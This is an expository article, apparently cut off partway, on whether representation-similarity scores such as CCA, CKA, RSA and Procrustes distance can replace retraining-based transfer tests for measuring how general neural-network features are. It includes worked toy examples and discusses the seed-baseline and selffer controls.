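# Representation-similarity scores as substitutes for transfer-learning tests of feature generality

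## What feature generality is and how retraining measures it

Feature generality is the extent to which something a neural network learned on one task is useful for another. The concept comes from transfer learning, the practice of reusing part of a trained network on a new problem, often because the new problem has too few labelled examples to train a good network from scratch. Some parts of a network can be reused nearly unchanged, while others are of little use outside the task they were trained on. The direct way to tell them apart is to reuse them and measure the accuracy, which requires training a new network for each layer tested. Comparing the activity inside existing networks takes less computation.

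### Layers, seeds, freezing and probes

A neural network is a stack of *layers*, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's *activation* for that input, which it passes to the layer above. In an image classifier, the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer has one neuron per class. Many of the experiments below use convolutional networks, in which layers slide small filters over the image to detect the same patterns at every position. A *feature* is, loosely, the pattern that a neuron or group of neurons responds to. To study a layer, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through the network and record the layer's activations in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's *representation* of those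 inputs.

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together, in small steps, to reduce the error on labelled examples. The *random seed*, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the examples. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds typically end up about equally accurate but with quite different weights.

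To reuse a trained network, someone copies its first *n* layers into a new one, adds randomly initialized layers on top and trains on the new task. The copied layers can be *frozen*, with their weights fixed while the new layers learn, or *fine-tuned*, with their weights updated too. Freezing is more informative for measuring generality because fine-tuned layers can change so much that good final accuracy is little evidence of how general the copied features were.

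A *linear probe* is the smallest version of the frozen test. It trains only a linear classifier on one layer's representation. Probes are quick enough to run in bulk. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. However, a probe can detect only information that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can extract, whereas several new layers can extract information that the old layer encodes in a less accessible form.

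The same study supplies an example of *rank correlation*, a statistic that matters whenever one asks whether two measures put layers or tasks in the same order. For each of 18 image datasets, Odonnat and colleagues had two numbers: how badly ordinary final-layer probes did on it, and how much accuracy rose when they probed the best location in the network instead. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number by its position in the ordering and measures how far the two orderings agree. With *N* items, no ties, and *d* the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

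ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Here it was 0.87, so the harder datasets tended to gain more. Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the gaps between items, which makes it useful for comparing measures with different units, such as an accuracy and a similarity score.

### A definition that needs two tasks

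The standard definition of generality and the standard experiment for measuring it come from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. Practitioners already took for granted that convolutional networks trained on natural images nearly always learn colour blobs and striped, oriented edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, in their first layer, even when the datasets and training objectives differ. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) shows the same consistency across architectures trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The top layer, however, is specific to its dataset, because each of its neurons stands for one of that dataset's classes. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between, and Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where this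 happens and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

They define the generality of features that a network has learned on task A as the degree to which the features also work for another task, B. *Specificity* is the opposite, or how much performance is lost when the features are transferred to B.

By this definition, a layer's generality depends on the target task B and may change if B changes. ImageNet contains 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to snow leopard. If its classes are split at random, each half gets about six or seven of them, and the cat detectors that a network develops on one half should work well on the other. If all the animals are in B and all the artefacts are in A, no class in A requires a cat detector. Features may also transfer better from A to B than from B to A. The common shorthand "early layers are general" specifies neither the pair of tasks nor the direction of transfer.

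### The 2014 protocol

Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. On each group they trained an eight-layer convolutional network of the AlexNet type, the design that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. These two networks are baseA and baseB. Then, for every *n* from 1 to 7, they built four more kinds of network, all with B as the target task. (There is no *n* = 8, since copying all eight layers would leave nothing to train on B.)

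| Network | First *n* layers | Remaining layers | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BnB, the "selffer" | from baseB, frozen | new, trained on B | baseB | damage from cutting the network in two |
| AnB, the frozen transfer test | from baseA, frozen | new, trained on B | BnB | specificity of the features to A |
| BnB+ | from baseB, fine-tuned | new, trained on B | baseB | effect of the extra training time |
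| AnB+ | from baseA, fine-tuned | new, trained on B | BnB+ | lasting benefit of having seen A |

A3B has three frozen layers trained on A, followed by five new layers trained on B. If A3B does as well as baseB, the third-layer features are general with respect to B. If it does worse, the features may be specific to A, but the shortfall alone doesn't prove it.

The selffer control exists because that reading can be wrong. B3B has frozen layers too, but they come from a network trained on the very task that B3B has to solve. Its features cannot be specific to some other task. If B3B nevertheless falls short of baseB, the loss must come from the surgery itself: the new upper layers failed to find their way back to a solution that joint training had found the first time. The total loss therefore has two parts,

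acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)],

where acc is accuracy on held-out images of task B. Only the second bracket is about specificity. The subtraction does assume that cutting baseA does about as much damage as cutting baseB. With two random halves of the same dataset that is a reasonable assumption, and it gets shakier as the two tasks grow apart.

### What the experiment found

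The base networks classified 62.5% of held-out images correctly. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, since networks with one or two frozen layers from A were practically as accurate on B as baseB. Researchers already largely expected this of the first layer, but the result for the second was new.

The transfer networks lost a little accuracy when cut at layer 3 and more from layer 4 up. The selffer networks, which serve as the control, also lost accuracy when cut at layers 3 to 6, with the largest losses at 4 and 5, and had nearly recovered by layers 6 and 7. Most of the transfer networks' loss therefore came from the cut itself in layers 3 to 5, and from specificity in layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the results would look like a gradual shift from general to specific features starting at layer 3.

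Yosinski and colleagues called the first effect *fragile co-adaptation*. Neurons in neighbouring layers come to depend on one another during training in ways that the upper layers alone cannot relearn. Near the top there is little left to relearn, so cutting the network there does little harm to performance. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) provides some later evidence for this dependence. In an experiment on AlexNet, the first layer was trained alone for 80 epochs (passes through the data), with the upper layers fixed at random weights, until its features had nearly stopped changing. Those features improved significantly once the upper layers were trained too. So what a lower layer learns depends on the layers above it, although this doesn't show that the result is fragile in the 2014 paper's sense.

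The most surprising result was that the fine-tuned AnB+ networks outperformed baseB, by 1.6% on average over all seven cuts and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer training cannot explain this, because the BnB+ networks trained just as long without improving on baseB. AnB+ networks still beat them by 1.4%, or by 1.7% when at least five layers came from A. Some effect of training on task A persisted through 450,000 further training steps on task B, and it helped even though B had plenty of data.

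To test whether generality depends on the pair of tasks, Yosinski and colleagues made a second split, with 551 classes of man-made things on one side and 449 classes of natural things on the other. They assigned most classes using the dataset's own hierarchy and the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and volcano as natural. At the last cut, layer 7, frozen transfer reduced accuracy by 8% with the random split and by 25% with the man-made/natural split, in networks of the same design. This is direct evidence that generality belongs to a pair of tasks. The second split had no selffer networks, though, so the comparison with the base networks includes any damage from the cut itself. This probably matters little at layer 7, where that damage was small in the random split. For the middle layers of the dissimilar pair, it remains unknown how much of the loss comes from co-adaptation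 and how much from specificity.

They also tried lower layers with random, untrained weights. An earlier result on smaller networks and a smaller dataset had suggested that random filters work almost as well as trained ones. In the eight-layer network, accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was near chance from the third on. Even features from the distant task beat random ones, so the 25% loss, though large relative to the best accuracy, is small compared with the loss from using random features. The near-chance figures call for some caution because the network with three random layers never converged in training, and other settings might have helped.

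The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, with few repetitions per layer, because each trained network took 9.5 days on a GPU.

### Later tests on other networks

The result about fine-tuning has held up least well. Plested and Gedeon (2022) point out in their survey, *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, that it rests on large, closely related datasets and one group of training settings, and that the 2014 experiments included no fine-tuned networks for the man-made/natural split. Practitioners still took "transfer as many layers as you can" as a template. According to the survey, repeats of the random-split experiment with properly tuned settings found that transferring more layers does not generally help. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) tested Inception v4, a much deeper network, in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*.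 Resetting one block of layers below the classifier to random weights before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9% on a dataset of textures and from 83.7% to 84.3% on the general-purpose Caltech dataset. It made no difference for car models, and for aircraft accuracy was slightly lower, by an amount well within the noise.

The frozen test also works on modern architectures, but these group their layers into blocks with shortcut connections around them, so experimenters usually freeze whole blocks rather than individual layers. For example, *Frozen Overparameterization* (2022) defines six levels of freezing for the 18-layer ResNet-18, from nothing frozen to everything except the final layer.

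Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, nearly repeated the 2014 sweep. Using ResNet-18 and a Wide-ResNet, they froze the first layers up to each possible cut, reset the rest to random weights and retrained. Their source tasks included artificial imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at several levels of fidelity, so they could vary the similarity of the tasks while keeping the labels the same. With 384 target images per class, the crudest imitation was useless as a source, and retraining the whole network worked best. As the imitations improved, the best cut moved towards the top of the network, which agrees with the man-made/natural result.

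They also found that the best cut moves down as the target dataset grows, which the 2014 design could not show. In a transfer from ImageNet to breast cancer images, the best cut with 5,000 images per class did about as well as the usual procedure (freeze everything except the last layer) with ten times the data. This dependence on dataset size makes the test harder to use as a measure of generality. When target data are scarce, freezing many layers can give the best results simply because fewer free weights means less overfitting, and the frozen features may then look more general than they are. This was much less of a risk for Yosinski and colleagues, who had 645,000 images per task. Gerace and colleagues compare the cuts only with one another, not with selffer networks, so their curves show where to cut but not why a bad cut is bad.

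Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) used a different control in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*. They copied the first *n* blocks from ImageNet networks, filled the remaining blocks with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. This separates the benefit of the copied features from the benefit of starting with weights of a sensible size. In vision transformers, the benefit of the copied features was mostly in the early layers, while in convolutional networks it was spread more evenly. For speech recognition, *Effects of Layer Freezing on Transferring a Speech Recognition System* (2021) reports the best results with the first two or three layers frozen.

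Most of the newer evidence comes from probes. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found that probe accuracy on new classes rose up to a certain depth and then fell in the remaining layers, which it calls the tunnel. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. In 39 of the networks, the layer just below the output kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets, while in four it kept practically all of it. The number of training classes, image resolution and data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images) strongly affected the drop, and the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least. Most of the widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet had no tunnel. It is therefore common for features to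 become more specific in the upper layers, but the extent depends heavily on the training data, so the 2014 curve shouldn't serve as a template for every network.

Results for large pretrained models also depend heavily on the target. For one version of the vision transformer DINOv2, Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the best location instead of the final output added 8.4 percentage points on a set of quick sketches but only 0.1 on photographs of flowers. The pattern by depth is even less consistent in language models. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) found no single most transferable layer in transformers, though the best one was usually near the middle. In older recurrent networks, the first layer was consistently the most transferable.

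A probe still doesn't test transfer. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) replaced chosen layers of the language model BERT with random weights, fine-tuned the whole model and recorded the change in accuracy. Layers with high probe accuracy on a task were neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on it. Because their test involves fine-tuning, it doesn't contradict probe results on frozen features, but it does show that a method that needs less compute than retraining can easily measure something else.

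### From retraining to comparing activations

The main reason to look for a substitute is the amount of computation that retraining takes. A full sweep requires training a new network for every layer and every pair of tasks, and as many again for the selffer control. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) applied the whole protocol, including controls, to small networks and measured specificity as the error of the frozen transfer networks divided by that of the frozen selffers. The tasks differed by a parameter that can take any value in a range, so there were infinitely many possible pairs, and the paper calls the retraining method "prohibitively expensive" for such problems. In practice, few people complete the sweep. *IRIS* (2026) says that the starting layer for adapting a vision transformer is chosen either by a computationally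 intensive search or by convention.

Comparing the weights of two networks takes little compute but doesn't work, because very different weights can do the same job. Gerace and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on one of its imitations had very different weights even in the first layer. Yet when they forced the first ten layers of the CIFAR-10 network to stay close to the weights of the other one, its accuracy hardly changed. We can instead compare the layers' outputs by running the same inputs through a network trained on A and a network trained on B, then computing a single number for how similar the two sets of activations are.

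*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026), which searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, used a probe and a similarity score to choose which blocks of a vision transformer to freeze before retraining it on real data. It reasoned that blocks whose activations had barely changed held general features. The 2014 protocol would have required retraining at every cut, with a selffer network for each one. Would a score computed from activations alone have led to the same choice as that protocol?

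## How similarity scores are computed and what each one ignores

Two separately trained networks almost never have identical activations, so a similarity score has to count some differences and ignore others. Whether it can replace the 2014 protocol depends largely on which ones it ignores.

All six scores below compare the activations of one layer from each of two networks, recorded on the same *n* inputs. These activations form a matrix X with *n* rows and p₁ columns and a matrix Y with *n* rows and p₂ columns, where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers and p₁ ≤ p₂. The networks may differ in design and the layers in width, but corresponding rows of X and Y must come from the same input. The inputs need no labels. Each column's mean is subtracted before the scores are computed, so a neuron's average activation doesn't affect them.

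Each column of X now describes one neuron as a pattern of highs and lows over the inputs. Different neurons' patterns usually overlap a good deal. The singular value decomposition rewrites them as combinations of orthogonal patterns a₁, a₂, … of length 1, and λᵢ measures how much of the layer's variance lies along aᵢ. The same decomposition of Y gives patterns bⱼ with variances μⱼ. The scores disagree mostly because they weight these variances differently.

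A tiny example makes this visible. Let u and v be two orthogonal, centred patterns of length 1. For a set of photographs, u might be high for animals and low for vehicles, and v high by day and low at night. Take two layers with two neurons each:

X = [√10 u, v] and Y = [u, √10 v].

Layers X and Y both separate animals from vehicles and day from night. In X, the animal–vehicle pattern has ten times the variance of the day–night pattern, and in Y the ratio is reversed.

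### Canonical correlation and two attempts to repair it

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds patterns that both layers can produce as weighted sums of their neurons. It first chooses one set of weights for X and one for Y so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, with correlation ρ₁. It then finds the next-best pair orthogonal to those already found, and continues until there are p₁ correlations. In practice, these can be computed directly as the singular values of QᵀP, where P is an orthonormal basis for the columns of X (a set of orthogonal, unit-length patterns that can be combined to build every column) and Q is the same for Y.

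Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give two ways of averaging them:

mean CCA = Σρᵢ / p₁ = nuc(QᵀP) / p₁

mean squared CCA = Σρᵢ² / p₁ = ‖QᵀP‖² / p₁

The nuclear norm, nuc, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm, ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both averages range from 0 to 1. In the example, u and v form a basis for both layers, so both correlations are 1 and mean CCA is 1. Replacing the original columns with the bases removed the tenfold differences in variance.

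CCA ignores how much variance each direction holds, which can be a weakness because many low-variance directions in a trained layer are mostly noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps only the strongest patterns of each layer, enough to account for 99% of its variance, before running CCA. The score is the mean correlation, which again ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the weaker pattern holds 1/11 of the variance, about 9%, so a 99% cut-off keeps both patterns and SVCCA is 1. With a 90% cut-off, X keeps only u and Y keeps only v, and SVCCA falls to 0. Real layers have many more directions and their scores won't usually change this sharply, but the result does depend on the cut-off.

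Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its own final state went on changing well after the network's accuracy had settled. They took these unsettled directions to be noise, and replaced the plain mean with a weighted one, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

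PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the *i*-th canonical pattern found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of neuron *j*. A pattern that is prominent in many neurons gets a large weight. On artificial data with a known shared part, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the similarity as noise dimensions were added, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed largely stable. PWCCA also runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is 1 whatever the weights, because every correlation is 1. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score, but this asymmetry is unrelated to the direction of transfer. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the terms inside the weights turns PWCCA into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

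### Comparing inputs with inputs

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons or patterns between networks. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two rows in X, which is large when the network responds to them in similar ways. This fills an *n*-by-*n* table, XXᵀ. Make the same table for Y, multiply the two entry by entry, add everything up and divide by the sizes of the tables. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long vector. The sum over pairs of inputs equals a sum of squared dot products over pairs of neurons, so Kornblith and colleagues can write linear CKA as

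CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA runs from 0 to 1. In the example, YᵀX has √10 twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 20. XᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, which gives a norm of √101, and YᵀY has the same norm. CKA is therefore 20/101, or about 0.20. Other measures of similarity between inputs can replace the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried one that decays with distance and found similar results in most experiments. They used the dot-product version, linear CKA, by default.

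Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the older method of this kind. It comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it for relating brain recordings to computational models when nobody knows which recording site corresponds to which unit of the model. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, applied it to networks trained on different visual tasks. They ran 500 images through each network and computed 1 − *r* for each pair of images, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the network's activations for the two images. This gives each network a symmetric table of dissimilarities, so they kept only the lower triangle. The score for two networks is Spearman's rank correlation between their triangles, which have 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 entries each. It runs from −1 to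 1.

RSA can use dissimilarities other than 1 − *r*, and the toy example needs one because *r* can only be 1 or −1 with two neurons. The example uses Euclidean distance and four photographs: an animal by day, an animal at night, a vehicle by day and a vehicle at night. In X, pairs that differ only in the light are closest, followed by pairs that differ only in the object, then pairs that differ in both. In Y, pairs that differ only in the object are closest, followed by pairs that differ only in the light, and pairs that differ in both are still farthest apart. If tied pairs share their average rank, the RSA score is 0.5.

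### Rotating one representation onto the other

Procrustes distance is the most literal comparison. Rotate (or reflect) X until it lies as close to Y as possible, and measure the mismatch that is left:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(YᵀX),

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections R. If the layers differ in width, columns of zeros make up the difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each centred representation by its Frobenius norm, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2, with 0 for a perfect match. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, uses the unsquared distance, which has a maximum of √2 after the same normalising, so published values aren't always comparable. (Anyone implementing this should take the last term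 from Kornblith and colleagues' appendix. Ding and colleagues put neurons in rows, and their printed formula multiplies the matrices in the wrong order for that layout.)

In the example, both squared norms are 11 and nuc(YᵀX) is 2√10, so the squared distance after normalising is 2 − 4√10/11, or about 0.85. No rotation would reduce this distance, since the two layers are already aligned as well as they can be.

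### Invariance and variance weighting

So two layers with exactly the same content get a perfect score from three of the methods and a mediocre or poor one from the other three. The methods disagree because they are *invariant* to different changes in a representation, meaning changes that leave the score the same. Three kinds of change matter most. An invertible linear map replaces X by XA, where A is any matrix with an inverse. It can stretch, shear and mix the neurons' activations, but it loses no information. A rotation is the special case that preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.

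| Score | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Weight of a direction with variance λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |
| SVCCA | unchanged only if the same subspace survives the cut-off | unchanged | unchanged | 1 if kept, 0 if dropped |
| PWCCA | changes | changes | unchanged | roughly √λ |
| Linear CKA | changes | unchanged | unchanged | λ² |
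| RSA, 1 − *r* | changes | changes | unchanged | no simple formula |
| RSA, Euclidean | changes | unchanged | unchanged | no simple formula; large λ dominates |
| Procrustes distance | changes | unchanged | unchanged only after normalising | λ |

PWCCA changes under rotation because its weights add up absolute values neuron by neuron, and a rotation spreads the same pattern differently over the neurons. It still equals 1 for any two layers connected by an invertible linear map, as in the example, so rotation changes the score only when the match is partial. RSA with Pearson correlation also changes under rotation, because it subtracts each input's average over the neurons, and that average depends on how the activity is divided among them. Raghu and colleagues saw SVCCA's partial invariance in practice with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron separately. They found nearly perfect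 similarity between batch-normalised layers and the layers just below, with the small difference arising because rescaling alters which directions make up the 99% of variance that SVCCA keeps.

The last column gives the weight of a direction when one compares a layer with itself. For CCA and CKA it follows from two formulas in Kornblith and colleagues' paper, rewritten here in terms of the patterns and their variances:

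mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Mean CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between every pattern in X and every pattern in Y, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two patterns. When a layer is compared with itself, CKA therefore weights each pattern by λ², where λ is the pattern's variance. Procrustes distance adds singular values without squaring them, so its weights are λ. In the example's layer X, the day–night pattern has 9% of the variance and counts for half of mean CCA, 9% of the Procrustes comparison and only 1% of CKA. A high CKA thus mainly reflects similarity in a layer's few strongest directions, with very little contribution from the rest.

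### Which differences a new layer can undo

Responding to a change of variance may be a fault in a similarity score, because the frozen transfer test can give the same result after such a change. The test trains new layers on top of the copied ones, and a new layer first multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If X is replaced with XA, where A is invertible, the layer can use A⁻¹W in place of W and produce the same output, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. This is the main argument for a score that no invertible linear map can change.

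In the example, a linear probe with no penalty on its weights does equally well on X and Y, whatever the labels. To produce the target u + v, it multiplies the neurons of X by 1/√10 and 1, and those of Y by 1 and 1/√10. The CKA of 0.20 and the Procrustes distance of 0.85 therefore reflect a difference that retraining the probe would compensate for. If a number *a* replaces 10, CKA becomes 2*a*/(*a*² + 1), which approaches 0 as *a* grows, while mean CCA stays at 1.

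Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of score matters less when the task is hard. They prove that if two networks are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron in the lower one, then the neurons in that layer must match one to one. This result doesn't solve the problem with CKA here. For common ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise, the theorem matches neurons only up to rescaling, and X and Y already match in that sense.

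Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but object that training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. In a linear probe trained on X, the error along u shrinks about ten times as fast as the error along v, so if training is stopped early, the probe may have learned to tell animals from vehicles but not day from night. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. If the probe minimises its squared error plus the sum of its squared weights, it recovers 10/11 of the animal–vehicle pattern on X but only half of the day–night pattern, and the reverse on Y. The variances therefore affect what transfers when there is little data or strong regularisation.

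*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives an exact link between similarity scores and linear readouts. For a target that assigns a value to every input, the best linear readout is fitted from each of two representations, X and Y, and the dot product of the two sets of predictions is taken. The score is the normalised average of these dot products over many targets. If large weights are not penalised when fitting the readouts, the score is mean squared CCA. If the size of the weights is the only thing penalised, it is linear CKA. Procrustes distance is stricter than these averages. A small distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but the distance can be large even when the readouts nearly agree, if the differences between X and Y are spread over many directions.

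The averaging assumes targets that are uncorrelated from one input to the next, which amounts to random labels, whereas generality concerns one particular task B. With CKA's kind of readout, the target u gives predictions of 10u from X and u from Y, which correlate perfectly, but the target u + v gives 10u + v and u + 10v, whose correlation is only 0.20. The layers are therefore interchangeable for one task and not for the other, and no single score that leaves out the labels can show both results.

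*GULP* (2022) uses the worst-case gap over regression tasks to define a family of distances that fall between these extremes, with an adjustable penalty. In preliminary experiments, these distances failed to predict performance when the task changed from linear regression to logistic prediction, the usual form of a classification probe. Most transfer tests measure classification accuracy, so this result calls for some caution.

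Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude that a score's invariances implicitly select a family of predictors. Two representations that differ for a restricted family may be equivalent for a more flexible one. The 2014 protocol used a very flexible family, with several new layers above most cuts and plenty of data to train them. It is therefore probably closer to CCA's unpenalised readouts than to CKA's, and could probably undo more differences between representations than either.

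Convolutional layers complicate this because they output a grid, with a value for every channel at each position in the image. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to turn the grid into a matrix. One treats each channel as a neuron and each position in each image as a separate row. The other treats every channel at every position as its own neuron. With the first method, CCA ignores any invertible linear mixing of the channels, which a new convolutional layer can undo. With the second, CCA also ignores scrambling of the positions, since that is an invertible linear map too. A new convolutional layer couldn't undo the scrambling because it applies the same small filter across the whole grid. So for convolutional layers, CCA can be too lenient, and CKA can still be too strict.

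Flattening can also give a layer too many neurons for some scores to work. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' rows are linearly independent, some invertible map turns its representation into that of any other such layer of the same width. A score that ignores all invertible maps must therefore treat the two layers as identical. A grid of 32 by 32 positions with 64 channels flattens to 65,536 neurons, far more than the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Small samples bias CKA too, though less drastically. Treating each channel as a neuron avoids the problem, and Raghu and colleagues recommend this for comparing the same layer in two networks. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each channel over all positions.

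### From a score to a measure of generality

None of these scores measures generality by itself. A CKA of 0.6 between the fourth layer of a network trained on A and the fourth layer of one trained on B could mean that the change of task changed the features. It could also mean that two networks of this design never score higher than that, even when trained on the same task.

The *seed baseline* tells these apart. Train several networks on A and several on B, all from different random seeds. At each layer, compute the score *s* for pairs of networks trained on different tasks and for pairs trained on the same task, then take the shortfall:

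½ [*s*(A, A′) + *s*(B, B′)] − *s*(A, B),

where A′ and B′ are networks trained on the same tasks from other seeds. If the shortfall is near zero, changing the task altered the representation no more than changing the seed did, and the layer counts as general with respect to A and B. A large shortfall counts as specificity. (For a distance such as Procrustes, reverse the sign.) The baseline does a job similar to that of the selffer control in the 2014 protocol, since it removes the disturbance that occurs even when the task stays the same. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* builds its own specificity formula on this comparison. Ding and colleagues use the baseline as a threshold, and count a difference as detectable only if it exceeds the difference between seeds.

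Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, image datasets with 10 and 100 classes. They computed linear CKA at nine layers, once with test images from each dataset. Networks trained on different datasets had similar representations in the early layers but not in the later ones. Similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, so the early agreement comes from training and not just from the shared architecture. We would expect this pattern if early layers are more general, but the experiment includes no retraining, so by itself it can't show that the layers with high CKA are the ones that transfer.

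The baseline similarity between networks trained on the same task can also mislead when it differs greatly between the two tasks. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, the same shuffle for all five, which the networks could only memorise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did, but the memorising networks were as similar to the correctly trained ones as to each other. Switching from shuffled to correct labels therefore seems to make no difference to the later layers if the memorising networks are the baseline, but a large difference if the correctly trained networks are. A difference between tasks is hard to detect when networks trained on the same task already differ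 widely. Averaging the two baselines hides the disagreement between them, so it is better to report both.

The baseline also doesn't remove CKA's sensitivity to variance. Suppose every network trained on A learned layer X from the example, and every network trained on B learned layer Y. CKA would be 1 for pairs trained on the same task and 0.20 for pairs trained on different tasks, and the shortfall of 0.80 would make the layer look highly specific. Mean CCA would show no shortfall. The frozen test would also show none if it trained an unpenalised linear layer on top to convergence.

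## What similarity does and does not imply about transfer

Using a similarity score to measure generality assumes that if a representation works well for many tasks, well-trained networks learning any of those tasks will find similar representations. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* states this assumption. It then replaces the 2014 definition, in which a layer is general if other tasks can use it, with one in which a layer is general if networks trained on those tasks consistently learn similar layers.

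The assumption is that networks trained on different tasks will converge on similar features when those features are useful for both tasks. If this is true, a low similarity score is evidence that a layer won't transfer. It doesn't follow that a layer with a high score will transfer. That conclusion needs a separate argument, and either one could be wrong even if the other is right.

### When several representations serve equally well

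A low similarity score is evidence of specificity only if networks have little choice of representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much choice there is in the simplest network with a hidden layer, which has two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. W₁ maps the input to the hidden representation, and W₂ maps that to the output. W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden representation, and such changes don't affect CCA scores. But if the task depends on only some directions of the input, W₁ can pass on other directions too, as long as W₂ cancels them. Two networks can then compute the same function while their hidden layers carry different information, and this difference does affect CCA scores. Braun and colleagues showed how loose the constraint is by picking a perfect solution whose hidden activations, plotted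 as points, form the shape of an elephant.

Suppose task A depends only on the animal–vehicle pattern u, and task B also depends on the day–night pattern v. One network may solve A perfectly with a layer that discards v, and another may do so with a layer that keeps it. Only the second network's layer is useful for transfer to B.

Requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice to solutions in which the training data alone determine how similar the hidden-layer representations of any two inputs are. Minimising the sum of the squared weights, which the common penalty weight decay encourages, also has this effect, although it generally leads to a different representation. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on a second dataset does not narrow the choice.

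Even then, similarity and transfer measure different things. Let M be the best linear map for a task, with singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. In the solution with the smallest weights, the hidden layer is √S Vᵀ times the input, up to a rotation. A new linear readout can compute any linear map that depends on the input only through the directions in V, so a layer trained on task A transfers to task B whenever A's directions include all those B needs. The CKA between the two tasks' layers is 1 only if the tasks use the same directions in the same proportions, which is a stricter condition.

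Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network. They trained one with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They needed an optimiser to find this solution, though, and the theory doesn't cover which solutions ordinary training reaches. The result shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that convergence is rare.

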